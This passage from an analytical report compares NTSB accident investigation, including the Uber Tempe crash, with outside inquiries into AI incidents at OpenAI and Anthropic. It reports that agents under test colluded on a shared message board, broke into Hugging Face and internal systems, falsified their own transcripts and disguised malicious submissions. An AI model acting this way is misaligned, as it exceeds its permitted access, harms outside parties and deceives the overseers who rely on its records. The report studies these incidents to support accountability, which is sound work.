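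Detailed rules may also become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency suits AI better than prescriptive rules because the technology changes faster than such rules can. A list of data to preserve is open to this objection. Lawmakers writing one in 2025 might have required developers to keep a model's chain of thought but omitted the extra information investigators need to rerun a model with recurrent depth. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to keep whatever an investigator would need to reconstruct an incident, and having NIST or a similar body maintain the list.

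## How transport accident investigators work

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious air crashes in the United States. It has permanent staff, legal powers to obtain evidence, and a procedure that airlines and manufacturers already know, so nobody has to negotiate after a crash over who will investigate or what they may see. Its investigations are the standard example of no-blame inquiry. The NTSB has also investigated a death involving experimental driving software, working largely from the developer's own data and documents.

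### An investigator that does not regulate

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also housed the agencies that write safety rules for aircraft and roads. This was awkward because the board might find that a rule was too weak or that the regulator had failed to enforce it. A 1974 law cut the board's ties with the department, and it has been independent since April 1975. NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) explains that the board has no authority to regulate transport or start enforcement action. It can only publish its findings and recommend changes.

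The president nominates the five members of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them. The board's governing law, Chapter 11 of Title 49 of the US Code, gives members five-year terms and allows no more than three from one political party. At least three must have technical qualifications in fields such as safety engineering or accident reconstruction.

The NTSB is small for the amount of work it does. It had 416 staff at the end of September 2025, down from 445 the year before, and a budget of $145 million. Each year it takes on more than 1,300 new accidents and incidents in the United States and helps with about 450 abroad. It has to investigate every civil aviation accident, but it chooses which road crashes to take. Investigators handle most cases without travelling. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 242 domestic launches that year, along with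 1,436 finished reports and 131 new recommendations. The report also lists, over about 20 pages, pipeline and railway investigations that the law required and the board did not complete.

The principle that investigators should not assign blame is set internationally by Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Annex 13 makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of an investigation, and adds that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Courts and regulators can still assign blame or liability in separate proceedings. Annex 13 also entitles the countries that designed, built, registered or operated an aircraft to take part in the investigation, which is why the NTSB works on so many foreign cases.

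There are two main reasons for this rule. The people who know most about an accident are often those who might have caused it, and they are likely to say more to someone who isn't judging them. Blame can also end an inquiry too early, since an investigator who has found a careless pilot may not ask whether the airline's training or the cockpit's design made the mistake easy.

A no-blame report can still describe what a person did wrong, sometimes bluntly, but a separate statute bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

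### From the first call to the board's vote

Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident. They must do the same for certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody was hurt. The board therefore learns of some near misses without relying on voluntary reports.

An on-call team leaves for the site of a major accident within hours. An investigator-in-charge leads it, and specialists run separate groups on subjects such as engines, weather and human performance. The NTSB learned of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the day after it happened. According to its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the team covered the road, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and the onboard recorders.

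Investigators first secure the evidence, and the law gives them strong powers to do so. They can enter the site and inspect any related records, including electronic ones. They can require an operator or manufacturer to hand over recordings, the information needed to read them, and enough design data for the NTSB to run its own simulations. They can require the same of a manufacturer's suppliers and parent company. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents from anywhere in the country. If someone ignores a subpoena, a federal court can enforce it and punish continued refusal as contempt.

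Only the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) decides how to test a piece of evidence, who does the test and who watches. This matters because some tests destroy the part and cannot be repeated. The NTSB's investigation also takes priority over those of other federal agencies, although they can still gather information for their own purposes. If the attorney general finds signs of an intentional crime, the FBI takes the lead and the NTSB can continue its own investigation.

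Investigators' power to demand records is of little use if nobody made the records. The panel that blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet was missing four critical bolts when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing workers had opened the panel during factory repairs without making the record that company rules required. The NTSB worked out what had happened to the panel but could not establish who had done the work.

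The NTSB has too few staff to have an expert on every engine, ship and signalling system, so under its party system it invites companies, agencies and unions connected to the accident to contribute technical staff. These people join the specialist groups and work under the NTSB's direction. The rules bar lawyers and anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. Parties agree not to release information from the investigation. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation because the company had given reporters details that were not yet public.

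Each group gathers facts and leaves the question of cause for later. Its members, including those from the parties, check the notes for accuracy, and the NTSB specialist in charge then writes a factual report. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe crash, for example, is a 16-page account of the car and its driving software. For major accidents, the NTSB usually also publishes a short preliminary report after about a month, though its details can change. In Tempe, the NTSB first said the software recognised the need for emergency braking about 1.3 seconds before impact, as KQED's *Safety Agency* reported, but the final figure was 1.2 seconds.

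The NTSB then puts the factual reports and much of the supporting evidence in a public docket. By law it cannot publish cockpit sound recordings, but it releases the relevant parts of the transcript. The board sometimes questions witnesses in public too. Its hearing on the January 2025 collision over Washington lasted 33 hours over three days.

The NTSB excludes the parties from the analysis, but they can submit their own view of the cause in writing. Other government agencies may help with the investigation, but only the NTSB's staff draft the analysis and only the board decides the probable cause. The board's members debate the draft at a public meeting, amend it if they wish, and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. A member who disagrees, or agrees for different reasons, can publish a separate statement.

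After the vote, the board follows up its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt each one in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the replies and reports to Congress each year on recommendations that it closed because the response was unacceptable. After the Tempe crash, NTSB (2019) wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, on 11 December. NHTSA (2020) replied on 6 March, 86 days later.

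### The Uber crash in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with driving software it was developing. An Uber employee, known as the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

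The SUV had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Uber gave the NTSB all the data that these sensors and the software had recorded, and investigators used it to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle, not in the SUV's path |
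| 5.2 | 44.6 | Classified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown", and between predicting no movement and movement along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around her |
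| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the SUV's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Handed over control when the operator turned the wheel |

The software had detected Herzberg in good time, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and it could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently recognised them as a pedestrian.

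Another design choice explains why the SUV did not brake hard once the software had recognised the danger. Uber worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. So if avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to act. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the force of the impact. The operator got no warning when the one-second wait began, so the first alert came a fifth of a second before the SUV hit Herzberg.

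The NTSB checked Uber's data against Volvo's own modules in the SUV, which had recorded some of the same information, and the two sets agreed. Investigators also checked the operator's statement that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet she used to communicate with the driving software. The tablet's data showed no activity at that time. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. A camera facing into the car had recorded her looking down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, including for most of the final six seconds.

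Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much better lit than the video from the forward-facing camera suggested. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But in a police test a few days after the crash, an officer driving the same SUV slowly could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

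The NTSB also examined Uber's documents and interviewed its staff. It found several decisions that had left the test driver as almost the only protection against a crash, so the lessons of the investigation went beyond keeping test drivers off their phones.

The Volvo came with a system that warned the driver and braked automatically. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. But Uber had not fully replaced the protection it removed. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its automatic braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB also cited a track test by Thatcham Research,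 a British car-safety organisation, in which the standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road while another noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler and that using one operator per car let it run more test cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet helped, but pointed out that the remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside them to notice if their attention drifted. This problem was predictable because people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

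Uber had cameras that could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. The company could not say how often they did, because it recorded a check only when it found a violation. Its records listed 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber clearly knew that some operators were using their phones. But without the total number of checks, investigators could not tell how common this was.

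Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's software, however, was poorly equipped to handle jaywalkers. The company had no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

In November 2019 the board adopted 19 findings. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

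The board did not name NHTSA in its statement of probable cause, but it found the agency's process for reviewing companies' safety plans inadequate. Submitting a plan was voluntary, and NHTSA had no process for judging the ones it received. The board recommended that NHTSA make the plans compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require developers to apply before testing. It asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same, and told Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety. NHTSA is part of the Department of Transportation, as the board was until 1975, so before then the board would have been criticising another part of its own department.

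### Do the parties steer the findings?

The party system brings the companies with the most to lose into the investigation. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study the NTSB commissioned from the research organisation RAND, found that the parties supplied knowledge the NTSB could not do without, but that many of them were also likely defendants in lawsuits over the same accident. This conflict of interest could damage the integrity of an investigation, or at least public trust in it. The risk was greatest in complicated accidents that called a design into question, since the manufacturer might be the only organisation that fully understood that design. RAND recommended that the NTSB make more use of independent experts from universities, government laboratories and elsewhere.

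The board's defenders can point out that it excludes parties from the analysis and has sometimes made findings against them. In the Tempe investigation, it criticised both Uber and Arizona's transportation department, which were parties. Parties may also have opposing interests. Volvo, another party in Tempe, had an interest in showing that its braking system would have worked, while Uber had to explain why it had switched the system off.

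These are good answers to the claim that parties dictate the result. They are weaker against subtler influence, where an engineer steers a group away from a line of inquiry or doesn't mention a document nobody has asked for. Readers of the public docket can't see evidence that never reached it. Injured people and families have no technical staff in the groups to counter this influence, so RAND's remedy of more outside experts still seems right.

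RAND also criticised short statements of probable cause, because accidents rarely have a single cause. In the Tempe report, for example, most of the NTSB's analysis concerns Uber's management and government oversight, but the probable cause statement begins with the operator being distracted by her phone. Someone who reads only the first sentence of that statement could easily miss the more useful lessons for other developers.

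### Recommendations without force

NTSB recommendations are not binding. The board had issued 15,682 of them by September 2025. Many safety features in aircraft and cars began as recommendations, but other recommendations have gone years without being adopted.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Less than two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board called the layout of helicopter and airliner routes near the airport an "intolerable risk" and issued urgent recommendations, which the Secretary of Transportation acted on immediately. The board completed its investigation in January 2026 with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It directed much of its criticism at the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, which had data on thousands of close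 encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport but had not acted on the danger.

One of the main recommendations was to equip more aircraft with receivers that show pilots the positions of others nearby. The board had been asking for this technology since 2008. In December 2025 the Senate passed a bill to require it. The bill failed in the House of Representatives in February 2026, when it won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support, citing cost and security. House committee leaders preferred their own bill. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the original version of that bill did not go far enough.

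Giving the board the power to issue orders would have avoided that delay, but the board would then have had to weigh the cost of each measure, as a regulator does, and companies would have had more reason to fight its findings in court. After a later accident, it might have had to investigate its own rules. Under the present arrangement, the board says what would make transport safer and leaves others to explain publicly why they won't do it. This works best when the public is paying attention, as it was after the Washington collision. A recommendation about an obscure risk can go unadopted for years with little consequence for those who ignore it.

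### Slow reports

Full investigations usually take one to two years. The Washington collision took about 12 months, the Alaska Airlines case 17, and Tempe 20. If a report takes more than two years, the board must explain the delay to Congress and then update it every 90 days. The wait is hard on families, and it reduces the value of findings about technology that changes quickly. By the time the Tempe report came out, Uber had changed the parts of its software that had failed.

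The board can issue urgent recommendations before its final report, as soon as it sees a danger, and 14 of the 131 recommendations it made in 2025 were urgent. It also publishes facts before it has settled the cause. In the Tempe case, this let KPBS (2019) report about two weeks before the board's vote that the software had not recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Investigators had also been telling Uber about problems as they found them. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, 11 months before the report, it had put a second person back in each car and left Volvo's braking system on.

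Investigators also use some of the time to make their findings more accurate. The video was so dark that it seemed nobody could have seen Herzberg in time, and they needed tests at the scene to show otherwise.

### Dismissing board members

By law, the president may remove a board member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, well before Brown's term ended. Brown sued, alleging racial discrimination among other things. On 29 June 2026, while his suit was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in a case about another agency that presidents can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause, according to Newhouse (2026) in *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, according to Viviani (2026) in *Supreme Court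 upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies*. By early November a federal judge had upheld Brown's dismissal and rejected the discrimination claim, according to Moore (2026) in *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*.

The clause meant to protect members therefore now gives them little protection. This matters most when the government may be at fault, as in the Washington collision, which involved the Army and the aviation regulator. The board still criticised the regulator heavily in that case eight months after Brown's removal, so the dismissal does not seem to have intimidated the remaining members. Career staff carry out the investigations, and the public docket would make it hard for a compliant board to adopt a conclusion that the evidence plainly contradicts. A president could still delay an unwelcome finding by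 dismissing three of the five members without replacing them, because the board needs three members to conduct business, including voting on the cause of an accident.

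## Running an outside inquiry into an AI incident

No investigator has powers like the NTSB's over AI developers, so outsiders must negotiate terms with the company they are investigating, often while it is still working out what happened. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran the fullest inquiry of this kind so far, into the Hugging Face break-in.

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and METR published their report on 26 August 2026. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on OpenAI's internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

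### Who appoints the investigators and sets the questions

In a voluntary inquiry, the company decides whether to let investigators in and whether to invite them back. METR reduces one source of pressure by accepting no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free computing and access to models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In the OpenAI inquiry it used about $400,000 of free credits. METR could probably have paid for these itself, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, partly to investigate incidents. But it can't buy access to a company's transcripts, so it still depends on the company for that.

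OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI had linked itself publicly to the break-in, and the investigators started work that evening. The questions asked:

1. which models took part, and what OpenAI used them for
2. what instructions the agents had
3. what the agents did, in order
4. how they reasoned
5. whether they tried to conceal their actions
6. whether they worked together
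7. whether the nature of the ExploitGym test contributed

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The question is fair, because the test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require, and many of the agents that misbehaved had been given impossible tasks. The answer was also likely to attribute part of the misbehavior to the test and less of it to OpenAI's model.

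These questions are nearly all about what happened. They leave out what OpenAI's staff knew, what options they had and why they carried on. The two sides agreed to exclude OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs from the inquiry. The inquiry also left out the origin of the behaviour in training, which METR had proposed studying in a post the day before the agreement. For example, the alert of 27 June fell within the inquiry's dates, but none of the seven questions covered why the on-call staff had let the run continue.

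OpenAI set the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not check whether a model had gained such access earlier. The period also left out the agents' first message boards in May and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Investigators should determine when the trouble began, but a company that picks the start date in effect decides that for them.

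Three people could not have answered every question in six days, so some limit was sensible. But investigators can work from a short list of questions and still have the right to add to it when they find evidence of something it doesn't cover.

### Requesting records and choosing whom to interview

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for datasets and OpenAI's staff extracted them. This protects the company's secrets, and a developer has some reason to be careful. In an August 2026 security update, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and had tried to reach its internal data in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most sensitive information about unreleased models restricted to the researchers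 directly involved, who refer to it by codenames. Working on the company's premises reduces the risk further, but investigators then see only what staff have time to find for them.

OpenAI supplied two main sets of evidence. The first was a copy of the message board, which the investigators sorted into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its raw written reasoning.

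The investigators could not query the internal model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. This is a reasonable precaution, but without access to the model, investigators can't change one condition, such as the wording of the instructions, and see whether the model still misbehaves. They can only infer causes from what the model wrote in July. OpenAI could have let them run the model on an isolated machine, supervised by OpenAI staff.

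The investigators asked for people who were looking into the incident and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They asked about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together. This suited the seven questions, but an inquiry into what the company knew would have started instead with the team that noticed the messages in May, the on-call staff of 27 June, and the leaders who handled the 5 July alert.

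Some answers therefore rely on OpenAI's own statements. For example, METR could only repeat what OpenAI had said about the internal model's purpose, and it had no remit to investigate whether the model would have contributed indirectly to products.

### Checking whether the evidence is complete

The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. Their understanding changed a great deal over the next two days, mainly because they kept asking what was missing.

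| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too little for confident conclusions; the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | How agents reasoned about ethical limits; that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200, partly overlapping, for a total of about 1,300 | The order of events, who wrote and read which messages, and that agents had falsified parts of their own records |

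OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. This method finds only agents that did what the company already knew about. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board.

To test the earlier set, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on a much larger sample, which included about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and traced about a quarter of them. Allowing for some it had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, its report would have rested on less than a third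 of the relevant activity.

On 3 August, METR offered OpenAI a choice between supplying much broader data and publishing sooner with the gaps clearly described. OpenAI initially chose to publish sooner, but changed its decision after its own test confirmed how large the gap was. OpenAI deserves credit for running that test and reporting a result that made more work for it.

On the final set, the investigators traced a new random sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages. For another six, they found the agent or a script it had started, but not the exact moment. They could not trace the remaining message. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because if 4.7% of messages came from agents outside the set, a sample of 100 would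 still have about a 5% chance of containing at most one of them.

Nearly all the agents were included, but some of their activity was missing because some transcripts ended early or had gaps where the agent's environment reset. METR therefore estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

This method can only find gaps between two sets of records. It starts from messages on the main board, so it can't reveal conversations that took place elsewhere. The investigators did find some such conversations, and judged from the transcripts that they were a small minority. OpenAI estimated that at least 95% of the agents' messages within the same internal system were on the main board. METR found this figure plausible but did not check it carefully.

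The board might also have changed before anyone copied it. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so extensively, but could not rule it out. OpenAI also assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise. The investigators could have checked this themselves if OpenAI had lodged hashes of the transcripts with an outside party when the runs ended.

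### Reconstructing times and finding falsified entries

Investigators need to know the order of events to tell which agent started something and which copied it. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available.

The investigators worked around this by finding moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for instance by running a command that displays the date. They then estimated the times in between by counting steps. Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 300. The method would put step 250 at 14:15, but if step 201 had been a command that took 20 minutes, the true time would be about 14:25.

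To measure the errors in their estimated times, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. Known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covered stretches where times were easy to estimate. The investigators also chose 20 actions and asked OpenAI for the exact times, and their estimates were within a few minutes. The method was ingenious, but investigators wouldn't need it if developers logged the time of each action.

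Falsified entries are harder to deal with because they are meant to go unnoticed. The investigators found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they found were small, obvious tests. METR reasons that agents capable of hiding large changes would probably have left intermediate attempts behind, and it saw none. That argument is sensible, but it assumes that the agents developed their methods gradually and where the investigators could see.

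The 7% is better read as a minimum. On an earlier visit, an automated search for deception had missed the falsification, and the later search, designed to find it, missed at least one case the investigators knew about. They could have estimated how many others it missed by planting transcripts with known false entries among the real ones. If the search had caught 16 of 20 planted cases, for example, the 96 real cases it found would imply a total of about 120, or 9%. Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, so even that figure could be low.

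### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens (words or parts of words). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, picked out examples and wrote up their findings.

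METR reports that the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not make the most important findings stand out. The investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches on the final data. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR expects that the report contains similar errors that nobody has caught.

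The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious submission to Hugging Face, and the analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

Small changes in a definition can matter as much as errors. A search with strict criteria found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, found about 50%. A reader who sees either figure without its definition could easily misjudge how widespread the behaviour was.

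A more basic difficulty is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to interpret the evidence, and it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. When the report was posted on the online forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, several readers asked in the comments whether the investigators could have used another company's model or one whose weights are public, which the report left unclear.

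A model from another developer would also be biased, but it would be less likely to have the same bias. An openly available model could run on the company's own machines, so no transcripts would have to leave the company. Both models could be given the same few hundred transcripts, and it would be enough for people to read the ones on which the models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

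How fast the investigators could work also depended on OpenAI. The company raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. It also gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its usual safeguards, which had been interfering with an analysis that involved a lot of hacking. OpenAI was generous in both cases, but a less willing company could greatly slow an inquiry without refusing any request, so the processing limits belong in the agreement.

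Readers should therefore put more weight on findings that people checked against the original records, such as the traced messages, than on general impressions of the agents' motives. This doesn't make the AI analysis a mistake, since METR says an inquiry of this kind would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it.

### Who may redact and who publishes

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could outline the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. Between 1 and 24 August, the investigators exchanged several drafts with OpenAI. In response to its comments, they made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. The NTSB does not give the parties to its investigations a similar chance to edit its analysis.

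Most of the cuts were about how OpenAI builds its models. The private version had more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the internal model. It cut part of the method for estimating how much activity was missing from the transcripts too, so outsiders can't fully check that estimate.

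METR opens the report by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes a removal. This is useful because it tells readers whether a cut affects the findings without disclosing what was cut. They still have to trust METR's view of what was important.

One of the investigators has since argued that trust of this kind isn't enough, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An accountant can sign off a company's books in a few lines because everyone knows which standards the accounts have to meet. AI has no such standards, so other researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the conclusion follows from it.

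### Was the inquiry independent?

METR thinks the exercise set an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited the investigators back when they said the data were incomplete. METR's staff also found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming at a very busy time.

The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

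Critics on LessWrong thought the terms were unacceptable. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another wrote that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could remove material and could withhold access next time, while taking public credit for inviting scrutiny. That commenter praised the investigators' work and criticized OpenAI, and wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access the NTSB has, by law if necessary. Other readers replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return for more data, and that the report was much better than having only the company's account.

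The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the inquiry, but there is less evidence that it used that control to suppress unwelcome findings. The report contradicts OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it describes at length how the agents knowingly broke the rules. The inquiry's scope probably shaped what the public learned more than the redactions did, since a company has no need to cut findings about its managers' decisions if nobody was allowed to ask about them.

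### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR has agreed to investigate a second developer, Anthropic, over the attacks on three organisations that Anthropic described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it was planning an independent review with METR. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

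Preparing for the inquiry helped Anthropic find another incident. Anthropic had used AI agents to search for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Staff are more likely to notice missing records when they have to give an outsider a complete set.

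No results have appeared yet. METR's list of publications had no report on the incidents in late November 2026, and its home page featured none on 5 December, about three months after the agreement. The OpenAI inquiry took four weeks from agreement to publication. METR may be investigating more thoroughly this time, or other work at Anthropic may have taken priority.

METR's other work for Anthropic suggests what terms it can obtain, though the terms for the incident inquiry may differ. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

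The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic's offices and could publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

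A company's power to redact an outside report can matter a great deal. In November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are missing but still can't check the conclusions.

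Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that better access would not solve the problem, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is socially too close to the company. METR has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to step aside: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

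The point about revocable access is hard to answer. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company, and an evaluator who can work only while the company allows it is arguably dependent in that way. Social ties are a weaker reason to exclude METR, because few people outside the developers can do this work, and many of those who can will know someone inside. They are a good reason to disclose each investigator's ties and to include somebody from another field, such as an accident investigator or a security specialist.

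### Minimum terms for calling an inquiry independent

While inquiries are voluntary, a developer that has to accept every strict term may invite nobody, and the public would then have only the company's account. So it makes sense to welcome limited inquiries but call them "outside reviews". A company that wants the credibility of the word "independent" should have to give up control over the questions and the conclusions.

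The table sets out terms that would justify the stronger name and compares the OpenAI inquiry with them.

| Minimum term | OpenAI inquiry |
|---|---|
| The investigators have no stake in the company, take no payment from it and disclose their ties to its staff. | Partly met. METR took no payment but used free credits. |
| The investigators have the final say on questions and dates, and can extend both. | Not met. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreement excluded all but seven questions. |
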